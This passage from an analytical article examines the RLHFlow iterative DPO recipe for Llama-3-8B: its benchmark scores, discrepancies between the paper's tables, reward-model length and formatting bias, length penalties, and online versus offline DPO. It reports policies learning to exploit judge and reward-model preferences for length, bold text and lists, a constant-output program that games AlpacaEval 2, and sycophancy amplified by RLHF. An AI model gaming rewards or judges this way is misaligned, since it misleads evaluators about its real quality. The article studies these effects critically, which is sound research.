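| **Main model** | 8B | **31.3** | **8.46** | **29.1** |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8B | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |
| Starling-7B-beta | 7B | 25.8 | 8.12 | 23.0 |
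| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 70B | 21.2 | 7.89 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 34.4 | 8.95 | 41.1 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 141B | 30.9 | 8.66 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | undisclosed | 22.7 | 8.39 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | undisclosed | 30.2 | 9.18 | 37.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | undisclosed | 40.5 | 9.00 | 60.4 |

The offline DPO baseline scored 12.3 points higher than the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, 0.48 higher on MT-Bench and 16.8 higher on Arena-Hard, which is more than half of the main model's gain on each benchmark. This put the baseline level with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The main model scored another 8.8, 0.29 and 6.7 points higher, but the baseline was trained on different data, so the rounds of online training may not explain the whole difference.

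Two of these three gaps are too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) gives a standard error of 1.26 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2. If the error is similar for the other models, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the 8.8-point gap is nearly five times that. On Arena-Hard, *Arena Learning* (2024) gives a 95% confidence interval of 18.6 to 22.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the 6.7-point gap is also much larger than chance would explain.

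The 0.29-point gap on MT-Bench is less certain. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two averages of 160 ratings has a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap could be due to chance. These calculations don't account for variation between training runs, because each row in the table describes one trained model.

Among larger models, the main model beat Tulu-2-DPO-70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on all three benchmarks. It was about level with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 (31.3 against 30.2), but trailed it by 0.72 on MT-Bench and by 8.8 points on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts. The comparison with Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct shows the same pattern. AlpacaEval 2 was the most favorable of the three benchmarks to the main model, and its score there is not evidence that an 8B model had caught up with GPT-4.

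### Why some sources give 37.2

An earlier version of the workflow paper reported a score of 37.2% on AlpacaEval 2 for the main model, and the page for a related model, *LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final*, still lists that score. The final version of the paper attributes the score to a different judge configuration, "alpaca_eval_gpt4_turbo_fn", which Dong and colleagues preferred because it agrees better with human evaluation. They also warned that GPT-based evaluation "highly depends on the configuration".

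The main model scores 37.2 or 31.3 depending only on the judge's settings. This 5.9-point difference is about two-thirds of the model's lead over offline DPO, and the model beats Llama-3-70B-Instruct only at the higher score.

The other models' scores are the same in the table that gives 37.2 and the one that gives 31.3. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scores 22.9 in both, as it does in *Arena Learning* and *From Real to Synthetic*. The earlier table therefore probably compared the main model's score under one configuration with the other models' scores under another. Even if the preferred configuration is closer to human judgement, 31.3 is the fairer number for comparisons, because a judge that scores more generously might have raised the other models' scores too.

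Under the same alternative configuration, the main model's win rate was 45.4% before length correction. The correction lowered it by 8.2 points, which means the model had benefited from writing longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo. *From Real to Synthetic* shows the correction raising Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score only slightly, from 22.57 to 22.92.

### A checkpoint with higher scores

One checkpoint (a saved version of the model) scored 44.84% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7% on Arena-Hard, but Dong and colleagues set it aside because its scores on academic benchmarks had dropped significantly. They chose the model they presented by human evaluation on randomly selected test prompts, and they give no numbers for that evaluation.

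"RLHF Workflow: From Reward Modeling to Online RLHF" cautions that small models can overfit these benchmarks and that a finite set of test prompts may not represent real use. More training from certain checkpoints can make a small model match GPT-4 or Claude on a benchmark while its real ability remains limited.

That decision showed good judgement, but if academic scores helped decide which checkpoint to present, selection partly explains why the presented model's scores didn't drop much. A developer who ran the same recipe and looked only at chat scores could end up with a worse model and not notice.

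### How the answers changed

The workflow paper shows how the offline and iterative models each answered three prompts. Dong and colleagues found the iterative model's answers more detailed and better formatted, with more bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. They consider this clarity and structure a key factor in the iterative model's higher win rate.

When asked "What is Gremolata?", the offline model wrote one paragraph that named the ingredients of the Italian garnish. The iterative model listed them with a note on each and added variations, proportions and serving advice. When asked for the best exercises for beginners, the offline model listed ten with a line on each, and the ninth, squats and lunges, repeated two earlier items. The iterative model listed eight, with the names in bold and instructions for posture, sets and repetitions, and used about twice as many words.

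The third prompt is about what soil suits a cactus. Here both answers have numbered lists, and the iterative model's main addition is a recipe for mixing the soil. Its advice is not clearly better. The offline model's answer includes a warning against heavy clay soils because they hold too much water. The iterative model's answer omits that warning and describes a loam of sand, silt and clay as suitable, though it includes a suggestion to add coarse material for drainage.

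Dong and colleagues chose these few examples to illustrate improvement, so the examples can't establish how often the extra material helps, but they do make the benchmark gains easier to interpret. A reader who wants to start exercising would benefit from the repetitions and posture notes, but someone who only wants to know what gremolata is would find the answer in the first sentence of either version.

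### Academic benchmarks

RLHF sometimes makes a model worse at reasoning or factual accuracy, a cost that researchers call the alignment tax. Dong and colleagues looked for it with six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | SFT model | Offline DPO | Main model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K | School mathematics word problems | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
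| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 43.9 |
| ARC | School science questions | 61.4 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 59.5 |
| MBPP | Basic Python programs | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 61.1 |

Most of the differences are small for tests of this size. A score $p$ on $N$ questions has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is 3.7 percentage points for HumanEval's 164 problems. The main model scored 0.6 points lower than the SFT model on HumanEval because it solved 106 problems instead of 107. Its 1.5-point drop on MBPP and 0.6-point rise on MMLU are also too small to interpret.

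The main model's scores differed most clearly from the SFT model's on GSM-8K and TruthfulQA. On GSM-8K, it solved about 86 more of the 1,319 problems, a gain of 6.5 points, with standard errors of 1.1 for its own score and 1.2 for the SFT model's. On TruthfulQA, it gained 7.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. The 2.9-point gain on ARC is probably real too, but the evidence for it is weaker.

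Training in rounds contributed little to these gains. Offline DPO achieved 5.6 points of the 6.5-point gain on GSM-8K, and it beat the main model on TruthfulQA and ARC, though within the noise. Dong and colleagues think that the model acquired its abilities in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and that preference training helps it use them. They argue this because preference training used 60,000 prompts, which is orders of magnitude less data than the earlier stages used.

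Other experiments partly agree. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which shares an author with the workflow paper, reports a separate run of iterative DPO in which GSM-8K rose from 73.4 to 81.3 and TruthfulQA from 53.4 to 60.7. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also found higher TruthfulQA scores with a 7B model, but GSM-8K fell. The gain in mathematics therefore depends on the model and the data. The gain on TruthfulQA seems to be common after DPO of any kind. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used DPO to train the open model Apertus-8B on eight preference datasets, and the model's TruthfulQA score rose every time, from 54.2 to between 54.7 and 60.7.

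### Problems with the TruthfulQA scores

The workflow paper gives two different TruthfulQA scores for the main model. The table of academic results lists 60.4, as does the model's Hugging Face page. A second table, which compares reward models and length penalties, lists 62.2 for the main model and 60.4 for the concise model. The main model's other academic scores match across the two tables. Someone may have swapped two entries in one of them, but the paper doesn't show which score is right. Offline DPO scored 61.8, slightly below 62.2 and slightly above 60.4, but both differences are too small to matter.

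The score of 43.9 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct looks like a more consequential mistake. Both *Arena Learning* and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) report 51.65 for this model. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) reports 43.92 for the pretrained Llama-3-8B, so Dong and colleagues may have copied the pretrained model's score by accident. Using 51.65 reduces the main model's lead over Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 16.5 points to about 9.

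Training may also have included some of the test questions. The project used UltraFeedback, which takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, for both the reward model and the policy's prompts. Unless the project filtered those prompts out, the policy may have been trained on them with a reward model that had already learned GPT-4's preferences among answers to them. The rise on Apertus-8B suggests that this isn't the only cause of the improvement, since it occurred with datasets as different as HelpSteer and a collection of coding preferences. But TruthfulQA is still weak evidence that the main model became more truthful in general.

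### An outside measurement of a related model

The project's own researchers produced all of the main model's scores above. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face project that runs the same tests on many open models, measured a sibling, *LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final*. RLHFlow calls this an unofficial checkpoint and describes it as closer to the concise model. The leaderboard's automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, in *Adding Evaluation Results*, posted these scores:

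| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 53.34 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 29.79 |
| MATH, hardest level | 0.00 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.47 |
| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | 5.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 25.08 |
| **Average** | **19.96** |

Some of these scores look worse than they are. The leaderboard rescales multiple-choice results so that guessing scores zero. GPQA has four options per question, so a score of 4.47 means about 28% correct, which is still barely better than guessing. The zero on MATH may come from the format of the answers. The test requires an exact match, and a model that gets most school problems right would normally solve a few hard ones.

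IFEval is the most informative result. It uses a program to check whether a response follows exact instructions, such as a minimum number of words, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste. *From Real to Synthetic* lists 74.08 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 21 points more than the RLHFlow checkpoint. The two sources may score the test differently, but the gap is large, and the RLHFlow checkpoint was ahead on the chat benchmarks. In the iterative DPO run from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, IFEval rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, which suggests that the weakness comes from supervised fine-tuning and that preference training did little to repair it. The main model probably has the same weakness, but this is unconfirmed.

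### How researchers regard the benchmarks now

The main model did not lead AlpacaEval 2 for long. In June 2024, *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* reported 50.5% for a 7B model, the first open model to beat the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Best-of-n sampling with a separate 34B reward model raised this to 61.6%, above GPT-4o. Few people would have chosen the 7B model over GPT-4o for general use, so by then the benchmark was measuring how well developers had learned to get high scores from its judge on short, single-turn requests.

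Length control didn't fully remove the effect of length either. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey length limits and then changed only the limit. The length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%, a range about two-thirds as large as the main model's lead over offline DPO.

Deliberate cheating can push scores much further. Zheng and colleagues showed that a program returning the same irrelevant text for every prompt could score 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on the first turn of MT-Bench. The best verified AlpacaEval 2 score for a real model at the time was 57.5%. RLHFlow's printed answers are ordinary, relevant responses, so this attack gives no reason to suspect its scores. But it shows that a high score is informative only alongside the answers themselves or another kind of test.

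Researchers still use the benchmarks to compare training methods on small models. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses all three, and *S-SPPO* (2026) uses AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct among its starting models. A biased judge does less harm in these comparisons if every method starts from the same model and is scored with the same judge configuration.

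Not every newer 8B model with preference training beats the main 2024 model on academic tests. *When Data is the Algorithm* trained Apertus-8B on the largest of its curated data mixtures and reported 62.8 on MMLU, 60.6 on TruthfulQA and 60.7 on ARC, compared with 65.3, 60.4 and 64.3 for the main model. It used the same number of worked examples in the prompts as Dong and colleagues. The comparison mostly reflects how much these scores depend on the pretrained model, because Apertus-8B is not the strongest model of its size and its pretraining differs from Llama's.

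## How do the reward model's preferences, especially for long answers, shape the result?

The main model's answers are much longer than the SFT model's, and Dong and colleagues suspect that the reward model, which gives slightly higher scores to longer responses, is partly responsible. The preference is weak in any single comparison, but the training loop can amplify it. The loop selects the best and worst of many responses to each of 20,000 prompts, trains on them, and repeats the process with the new policy's responses.

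### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much selection by reward shifts any measurable feature of the responses. They wanted to explain why models agree with users' false beliefs, but the result also holds for length. Let $g$ be the feature and $u$ the share of the policy's probability that lies on responses with lower rewards. Choosing the best of $n$ responses changes the average of $g$ by

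$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of } n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(g,\, u^{n-1}\big).$$

Selecting responses by reward raises their average length if longer responses tend to rank higher. If length is unrelated to reward, the covariance between them is zero and selection doesn't change the average length.

Suppose rewards and lengths for one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.06. Of two random responses, the one with the higher reward is longer 52% of the time. The best of eight is longer than the worst about 55% of the time. With a correlation of 0.19, these figures are 56% and 65%.

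Even a small majority of pairs favouring the longer response can teach DPO to prefer length. At 55%, about 11,000 of a round's 20,000 pairs favour the longer response and 9,000 the shorter. What makes a good answer about limescale has little to do with what makes a good answer about tax, but every response has a length, so DPO can learn this preference from all the pairs at once.

Training can also move the policy further than selection does. Shapira and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty reduces to a shift in average length of $\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, r)/\eta$ when the distributions are normal. If rewards have a standard deviation of one point and $\eta = 0.1$, a correlation of 0.06 between length and reward raises the average length by 0.6 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.19 raises it by 1.9. These figures are illustrative because three short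 rounds of DPO don't reach the optimum. The next round starts from longer responses, and the same reward model ranks them.

### The measured correlation

Dong and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts and had the SFT model write several responses to each. (The text of their paper gives the number as eight, but a figure caption gives it as sixteen.) They computed the Pearson correlation between reward and length for each prompt, then averaged the correlations. The average was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for the project's reward model. A correlation from eight responses is very noisy, but the average over 2,000 prompts has a standard error below 0.01, so even 0.06 is clearly positive.

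They think the difference may come partly from three datasets in which the preferred responses are shorter on average. The preferred and rejected responses average 165 and 260 tokens in OpenOrca, 348 and 402 in Capybara, and 397 and 417 in UltraInteract. The preferred responses are longer on average in UltraFeedback (280 and 211) and SHP (174 and 89).

Their dataset statistics support this explanation. Averaged over all pairs, the preferred response is about 59 tokens longer than the rejected one in the three datasets that MIX1 and MIX2 share, but only 35 tokens longer in MIX2 as a whole, so the added data weakened the association between preference and length but did not remove it. However, UltraRM-13B also has a different starting model, and nobody trained two reward models that differ only in these datasets.

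### Charging for length

To shorten the answers, Dong and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward before ranking:

$$\tilde r(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - \lambda\,|a|,$$

where $|a|$ is the number of characters in the response and $\lambda = 0.001$, so every thousand characters cost one point. Suppose one response has a reward of 2.0 and 2,500 characters, and another has a reward of 1.4 and 1,200 characters. The penalised rewards are $2.0 - 2.5 = -0.5$ and $1.4 - 1.2 = 0.2$, so the shorter response now ranks higher. The penalty changes only which responses enter the pair. The DPO loss stays the same.

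This penalty is probably much larger than needed to cancel the measured bias. The penalised reward is uncorrelated with length when $\lambda$ equals the correlation between reward and length, times the standard deviation of the rewards, divided by that of the lengths. Dong and colleagues report neither standard deviation, but if they were, for illustration, one point and 800 characters, the neutral value would be $0.06/800 = 0.000075$. The penalty of 0.001 is about thirteen times as large and would make the correlation roughly −0.6. With the same spread of lengths, it would be neutral only if rewards had a standard deviation of about 13 points. The concise model therefore probably learned to prefer shorter answers rather than to ignore length.

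### What the penalty and the reward model changed

Dong and colleagues compared the main model with the concise model and with a third model, for which UltraRM-13B ranked the responses:

| Measure | Main model | Concise model | Trained with UltraRM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per character | none | 0.001 | none |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 31.3 | 38.1 | 20.7 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 29.1 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
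| Average length on Arena-Hard | 656 | 382 | 745 |
| GSM-8K | 80.7 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| HumanEval | 64.6 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| TruthfulQA (main model's score disputed) | 62.2 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| ARC | 64.3 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| MBPP | 60.8 | 62.4 | 60.8 |

The penalty made the concise model's answers 42% shorter on average than the main model's. The concise model scored 6.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 but 7.0 points lower on Arena-Hard, so whether the penalty appears to help depends on the benchmark.

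Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, favours long answers. As further support, they note that the model trained with UltraRM-13B beats the concise model there. But Arena-Hard also has harder prompts, and a short answer to a hard question may leave out something the user needs. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Length alone doesn't explain the results, though, because the model with the longest answers trails the main model by 4.8 points.

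The AlpacaEval 2 gain is also uncertain because the main model scores 31.3 or 37.2 depending on the judge's configuration, and the paper doesn't state which configuration produced the concise model's 38.1. If it was the one that gives the main model 37.2, the penalty raised the score by only 0.9 points.

Replacing UltraRM-13B with the project's reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.6 points and the Arena-Hard score by 4.8. The main model beat the offline DPO baseline by 8.8 and 6.7 points, so the choice of reward model mattered about as much as the choice of training method. With UltraRM-13B, the model scored 20.7 and 24.3 after three rounds of training, close to the offline baseline's 22.5 and 22.4, so training in rounds did not guarantee an improvement with a weaker reward model.

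The academic scores are less informative. Dong and colleagues write that accuracy drops more with UltraRM-13B, which they attribute to the reward model's poor reasoning accuracy. They suggest, for example, that it may give higher scores to code with many unnecessary comments. However, most of the differences from the main model are within the noise, and the model trained with UltraRM-13B still beats the SFT model on four of the six tests, including a 4.7-point lead on GSM-8K, a test of mathematical reasoning.

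"RLHF Workflow" also reports that the training loss fell further with UltraRM-13B, and suggests that this reward model's preferences may be more consistent and easier to learn. A strong preference for length would have this effect, since the policy can satisfy it by writing longer answers, whatever the prompt. A low loss therefore does not show that the reward model's preferences are good.

Each column describes one training run, and Dong and colleagues report only one penalty value. They also did not combine UltraRM-13B with a length penalty, which would have helped show how much of its disadvantage came from length bias rather than its other errors.

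### Bold text, lists and emojis

Length is only one of the superficial features that a reward model can favour. Several months after the workflow paper, researchers including Wei Xiong and Tong Zhang, who had both worked on it, examined others. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses with a particular feature, removed the feature, and asked several judges to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. These are the percentages for the version with the feature, from 200 pairs per feature:

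| Feature | Reward model | Preference model | ArmoRM | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| Lists | 68.5 | 93.5 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| Links | 64.5 | 84.8 | 27.0 | 87.3 |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, ...") | 59.5 | 47.8 | 28.5 | 88.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5 | 64.3 | 34.5 | 80.5 |
| Emojis | 15.0 | 70.5 | 55.0 | 86.8 |

The project's reward model almost always chose responses with bold text. Zhang and colleagues describe it as unbiased on emojis and exclamation marks, but it chose responses with emojis only 15% of the time and those with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time, which is a bias against both. The preference model, which Dong and colleagues had decided not to use for ranking, was more biased towards lists and links, so using it would not have solved the problem.

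GPT-4 Turbo, the judge for AlpacaEval 2, favors bold text and lists, as the reward model does. A policy that learns to use them can therefore earn higher rewards in training and higher scores on the benchmark. Length control does not correct for formatting. In some of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 preferred the better of two answers until the researchers added bold text to the worse one.

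The policy learned this formatting. On AlpacaEval prompts, 0.4% of the SFT model's responses contained bold text, compared with 41.5% of the RLHFlow iterative model's. The share with lists rose from 27% to 49%.

To test whether training in rounds amplifies a reward model's bias, Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased one towards bold text and lists. They used it to train the RLHFlow SFT model on 60,000 prompts, either all at once or in three rounds of 20,000. Bold text appeared in 4.2% of responses after the single large round and 26.9% after three rounds, while lists appeared in 44.8% and 55.6%, respectively. The first small round produced about as much bias as the single large one, so the extra bias came from sampling again from the changed policy, not from more data.

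Unlike the RLHFlow recipe, Zhang and colleagues updated the reference policy after every round, which weakens the KL penalty and may explain some of the extra bias. Despite its deliberately biased judge, their three-round policy scored 33.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 31.3% for the main model.

Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text from a set of 71,600 pairs, and a reward model trained on the remaining data chose bold text 57.5% of the time. Adding pairs biased toward bold text equal to 0.7% of the data, about 500 pairs, raised this to 88%. Adding the same share of pairs biased toward lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

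### Remedies in the loss and in the pairs

Length bias also occurs without repeated rounds of training. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that offline DPO produced answers longer on average than both the preferred and the rejected answers in its training data. The policy extrapolated the length difference between them instead of copying the preferred length.

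One remedy puts the length term in the DPO loss instead of the ranking. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* uses

$$-\log\sigma\big(\eta\,\Delta + \alpha\,(|a^w| - |a^l|)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the DPO margin and lengths are in tokens. Take $\alpha = 0.01$ and a margin of zero. If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, and if it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The label never changes, so a better long answer still wins, but the policy learns less from it.

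A length penalty in the ranking can also work if its size suits the data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ranked responses by the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. Preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones without a penalty, and 21 characters shorter with a suitable one. Comparing lengths in RLHFlow's pairs would show whether its penalty of 0.001 cancels the length bias or reverses it.

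RLHFlow's type of length penalty did poorly in a later test. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of iterative DPO on a Mistral-7B model. The penalty shortened the average answer only from 1,709 to 1,689 characters and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 13.1% to 12.2%. A term in the loss reduced the length to 1,613 characters with almost no change in win rate. This doesn't contradict the concise model's 42% reduction, because the test used a different reward model. A penalty's effect depends on the scale of the scores, so it needs retuning for each reward model.

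Kim and colleagues proposed controlling the variety of responses instead. They used GPT-4o to label which qualities, such as conciseness or vividness, had led people to prefer one response over another in a dataset. A classifier then assigned qualities to each new prompt so that their overall frequencies matched the original data, and the policy followed instructions based on those qualities when it responded. Answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 2,412 for the same training method without this step, and the win rate rose from 14.2% to 15.2%.

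Another option is to choose less extreme pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated up to 200 responses per prompt and found that pairing the best with the worst stopped helping, or did harm, as the number grew. Rejected responses worked best when their reward was about two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best pairing beat the usual one by about three points on AlpacaEval 2. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of RLHFlow's eight responses is on average only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so its setting is probably safe, but generating many more responses might not help.

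### Correcting the reward model

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove format bias from the reward model. They gave it two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and trained their sum on the preference data. An extra term in the loss pushed the quality score's correlation with the amount of formatting towards zero. With the quality score alone, responses with bold text scored higher 50.5% of the time and those with lists 53%, down from 89% and 92.5%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting the pairs with such formatting instead removed 57% of the data and lowered the Chat Hard score by seven points. They used the corrected model to re-rank existing chat models, but did not report training a policy with it.

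*SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find those that respond to formatting, such as the markers for bold text. These features appeared in early layers and transferred well between reward models, so the same set can help correct the bias in several of them.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a length penalty of the same form as RLHFlow's, repeating each setting with four random seeds. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. The model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. They suggest that a length penalty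 discourages hedging because qualifications add length.

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change in that experiment, and it barely differs between RLHFlow's main and concise models. The concise model's steady academic scores therefore don't rule out the same side effect. Dong and colleagues did not measure expressed confidence or open-ended factual accuracy, but other researchers could, because the weights of Salesforce's *LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-Concise-R* are public.

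## Which parts of the recipe produce the gain?

The main model scored 8.8 points higher than the offline DPO baseline on AlpacaEval 2, and Dong and colleagues present this lead as evidence for online training. But the two models differ in too many other ways for the lead alone to show that online training helps. Dong and colleagues trained the baseline on Nectar, a public dataset from the University of California, Berkeley, in which GPT-4 ranks several models' answers to each prompt.

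| | Offline DPO baseline | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Nectar | 60,000 from six other datasets |
| Responses | Other models' | The current policy's |
| Labels | GPT-4's rankings | The project's reward model |
| Pair for each prompt | Not reported | Best and worst of the samples |
| Training | One pass | Three rounds of two passes |

Both runs used batches of 128 pairs and the same peak learning rate. They differed in everything listed in the table, so any of those differences could account for part of the 8.8 points.

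It is hard to tell whether the baseline had too little training. Nectar has about 183,000 prompts, so one pass with a single pair per prompt would take about 1,430 updates, more than the 940 the main model probably took. But one pass may be too few for offline DPO. In earlier experiments, Xiong and colleagues found that the best offline model could appear after two or three passes, and usually wasn't the one with the lowest loss on held-out data.

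A cleaner control would sample eight responses to each of the 60,000 prompts from the SFT model, rank them with the project's reward model, and train the SFT model on the resulting pairs for as many updates as the main model had. It would differ from the main model only in that the main model's responses came from an improving policy. Dong and colleagues did not run this control. The later study of format bias trained the RLHFlow SFT model both ways, but it used a deliberately biased reward model, so cleaner evidence has to come from other models.

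### Equal label budgets on a 3B model

Xiong and colleagues had already run a better-controlled comparison for the theoretical paper behind the workflow. They replaced human annotators with a reward model, UltraRM-13B, so that they could label as many response pairs as they needed and treat the labels as correct. They used its scores, which they call gold rewards, both to label the pairs and to evaluate the trained policies. The policy model was Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, and the prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

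Offline DPO received 77,000 gold comparisons in advance. The hybrid method, an early form of the RLHFlow loop, received 25,000 in advance and collected the other 52,000 on new responses over three rounds. Each new pair had one response from the current policy and one from the initial policy, so this experiment tests new responses without the best-versus-worst rule.

Xiong and colleagues also tested two methods that use no new gold labels. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) trains a proxy reward model on the offline data, samples responses that approximate the best policy for that proxy, and runs DPO with the proxy's labels. Multi-step RSO does the same through the series of intermediate policies described earlier.

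| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts | Win rate against offline DPO (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50 | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63 | 240 |
| Hybrid iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67 | 263 |

The SFT model scored 0.27 on familiar prompts. A method's win rate is how often its response has the higher gold reward. The unfamiliar prompts come from UltraFeedback.

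With the same number of labels, the hybrid method beat offline DPO by 0.52 points, even though Xiong and colleagues favored offline DPO by using gold rewards to pick its best checkpoint. They also plotted reward against the KL divergence from the initial policy. Each round of the hybrid method reached higher rewards than the previous one at the same divergence, so the gains did not come only from moving further from the initial policy.

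The multi-step RSO result is more relevant to RLHFlow, whose reward model also stays fixed. Multi-step RSO produced 0.44 of the 0.52-point gain without any new gold labels. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on responses closer to the target policy's, and much less from new labels. Ordinary RSO gained only 0.10, which suggests that approaching the target in stages also matters.

Answer length explains little of the lead over offline DPO. Multi-step RSO's answers were as long as offline DPO's, and the hybrid method's were 9% longer. Length may explain more of the improvement between rounds. The hybrid method's average answer length grew from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third, and UltraRM-13B is known to score long answers higher.

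GPT-4 compared the policies on 100 prompts as a check on the gold rewards. The hybrid method won 42 comparisons with offline DPO, lost 13 and tied 45. Its result on unfamiliar prompts is unclear because one table in the paper gives a score of 59%, while the wins, losses and ties in another work out to 52%. Those counts are identical to RSO's, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

### The same idea at 7B

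Xiong and colleagues then used a stronger model and a setup much closer to RLHFlow's. They started from the SFT model behind Zephyr, took prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled eight responses to each, and ranked them with UltraRM-13B. In each round, they trained for two passes over all the pairs collected so far.

After three rounds, the model scored 24.17% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Dong and colleagues report 13.1% for Zephyr, which Hugging Face trained from the same SFT model with offline DPO on UltraFeedback. This comparison is fairer than the one with Nectar because both models started from the same SFT model and used prompts from the same source. The labels still differ, since Zephyr learned from GPT-4's preferences among other models' responses.

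Without length correction, the three-round model scored 30.49%. The correction takes off 6.3 points, which again suggests that UltraRM-13B had rewarded length.

Xiong and colleagues raised the length-controlled score by 10.6 points, to 34.79%, by using a stronger reward model, filtering the prompts more strictly, and adding prompts written by GPT-4. The gain is about as large as the gap between the three-round model and Zephyr. They made the changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown, but Dong and colleagues gained a similar amount by replacing only the reward model, UltraRM-13B.

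### How much do fresh responses add?

Other groups had tested online DPO before the workflow paper. In February 2024, Shangmin Guo and colleagues at Google used a language model to label pairs of responses from the current policy during training, and found that online versions of DPO and similar methods beat the offline ones. Two months later, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues reached the compatible conclusion that preference training "should leverage suboptimal, on-policy data".

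A 2025 Meta paper, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues), supplies the control missing from the workflow paper. The researchers started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that generates responses. The starting model wrote all the responses in the offline run, while the latest policy wrote new ones for every update in the fully online run. For chat, every run paired the responses that the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored best and worst. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution, both chosen at random.

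These are the results for DPO. The researchers trained separate models for chat and mathematics:

| New copy of the policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Math500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 updates | not reported | not reported | 58.9 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
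| Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 | not reported |
| Every update (online) | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |

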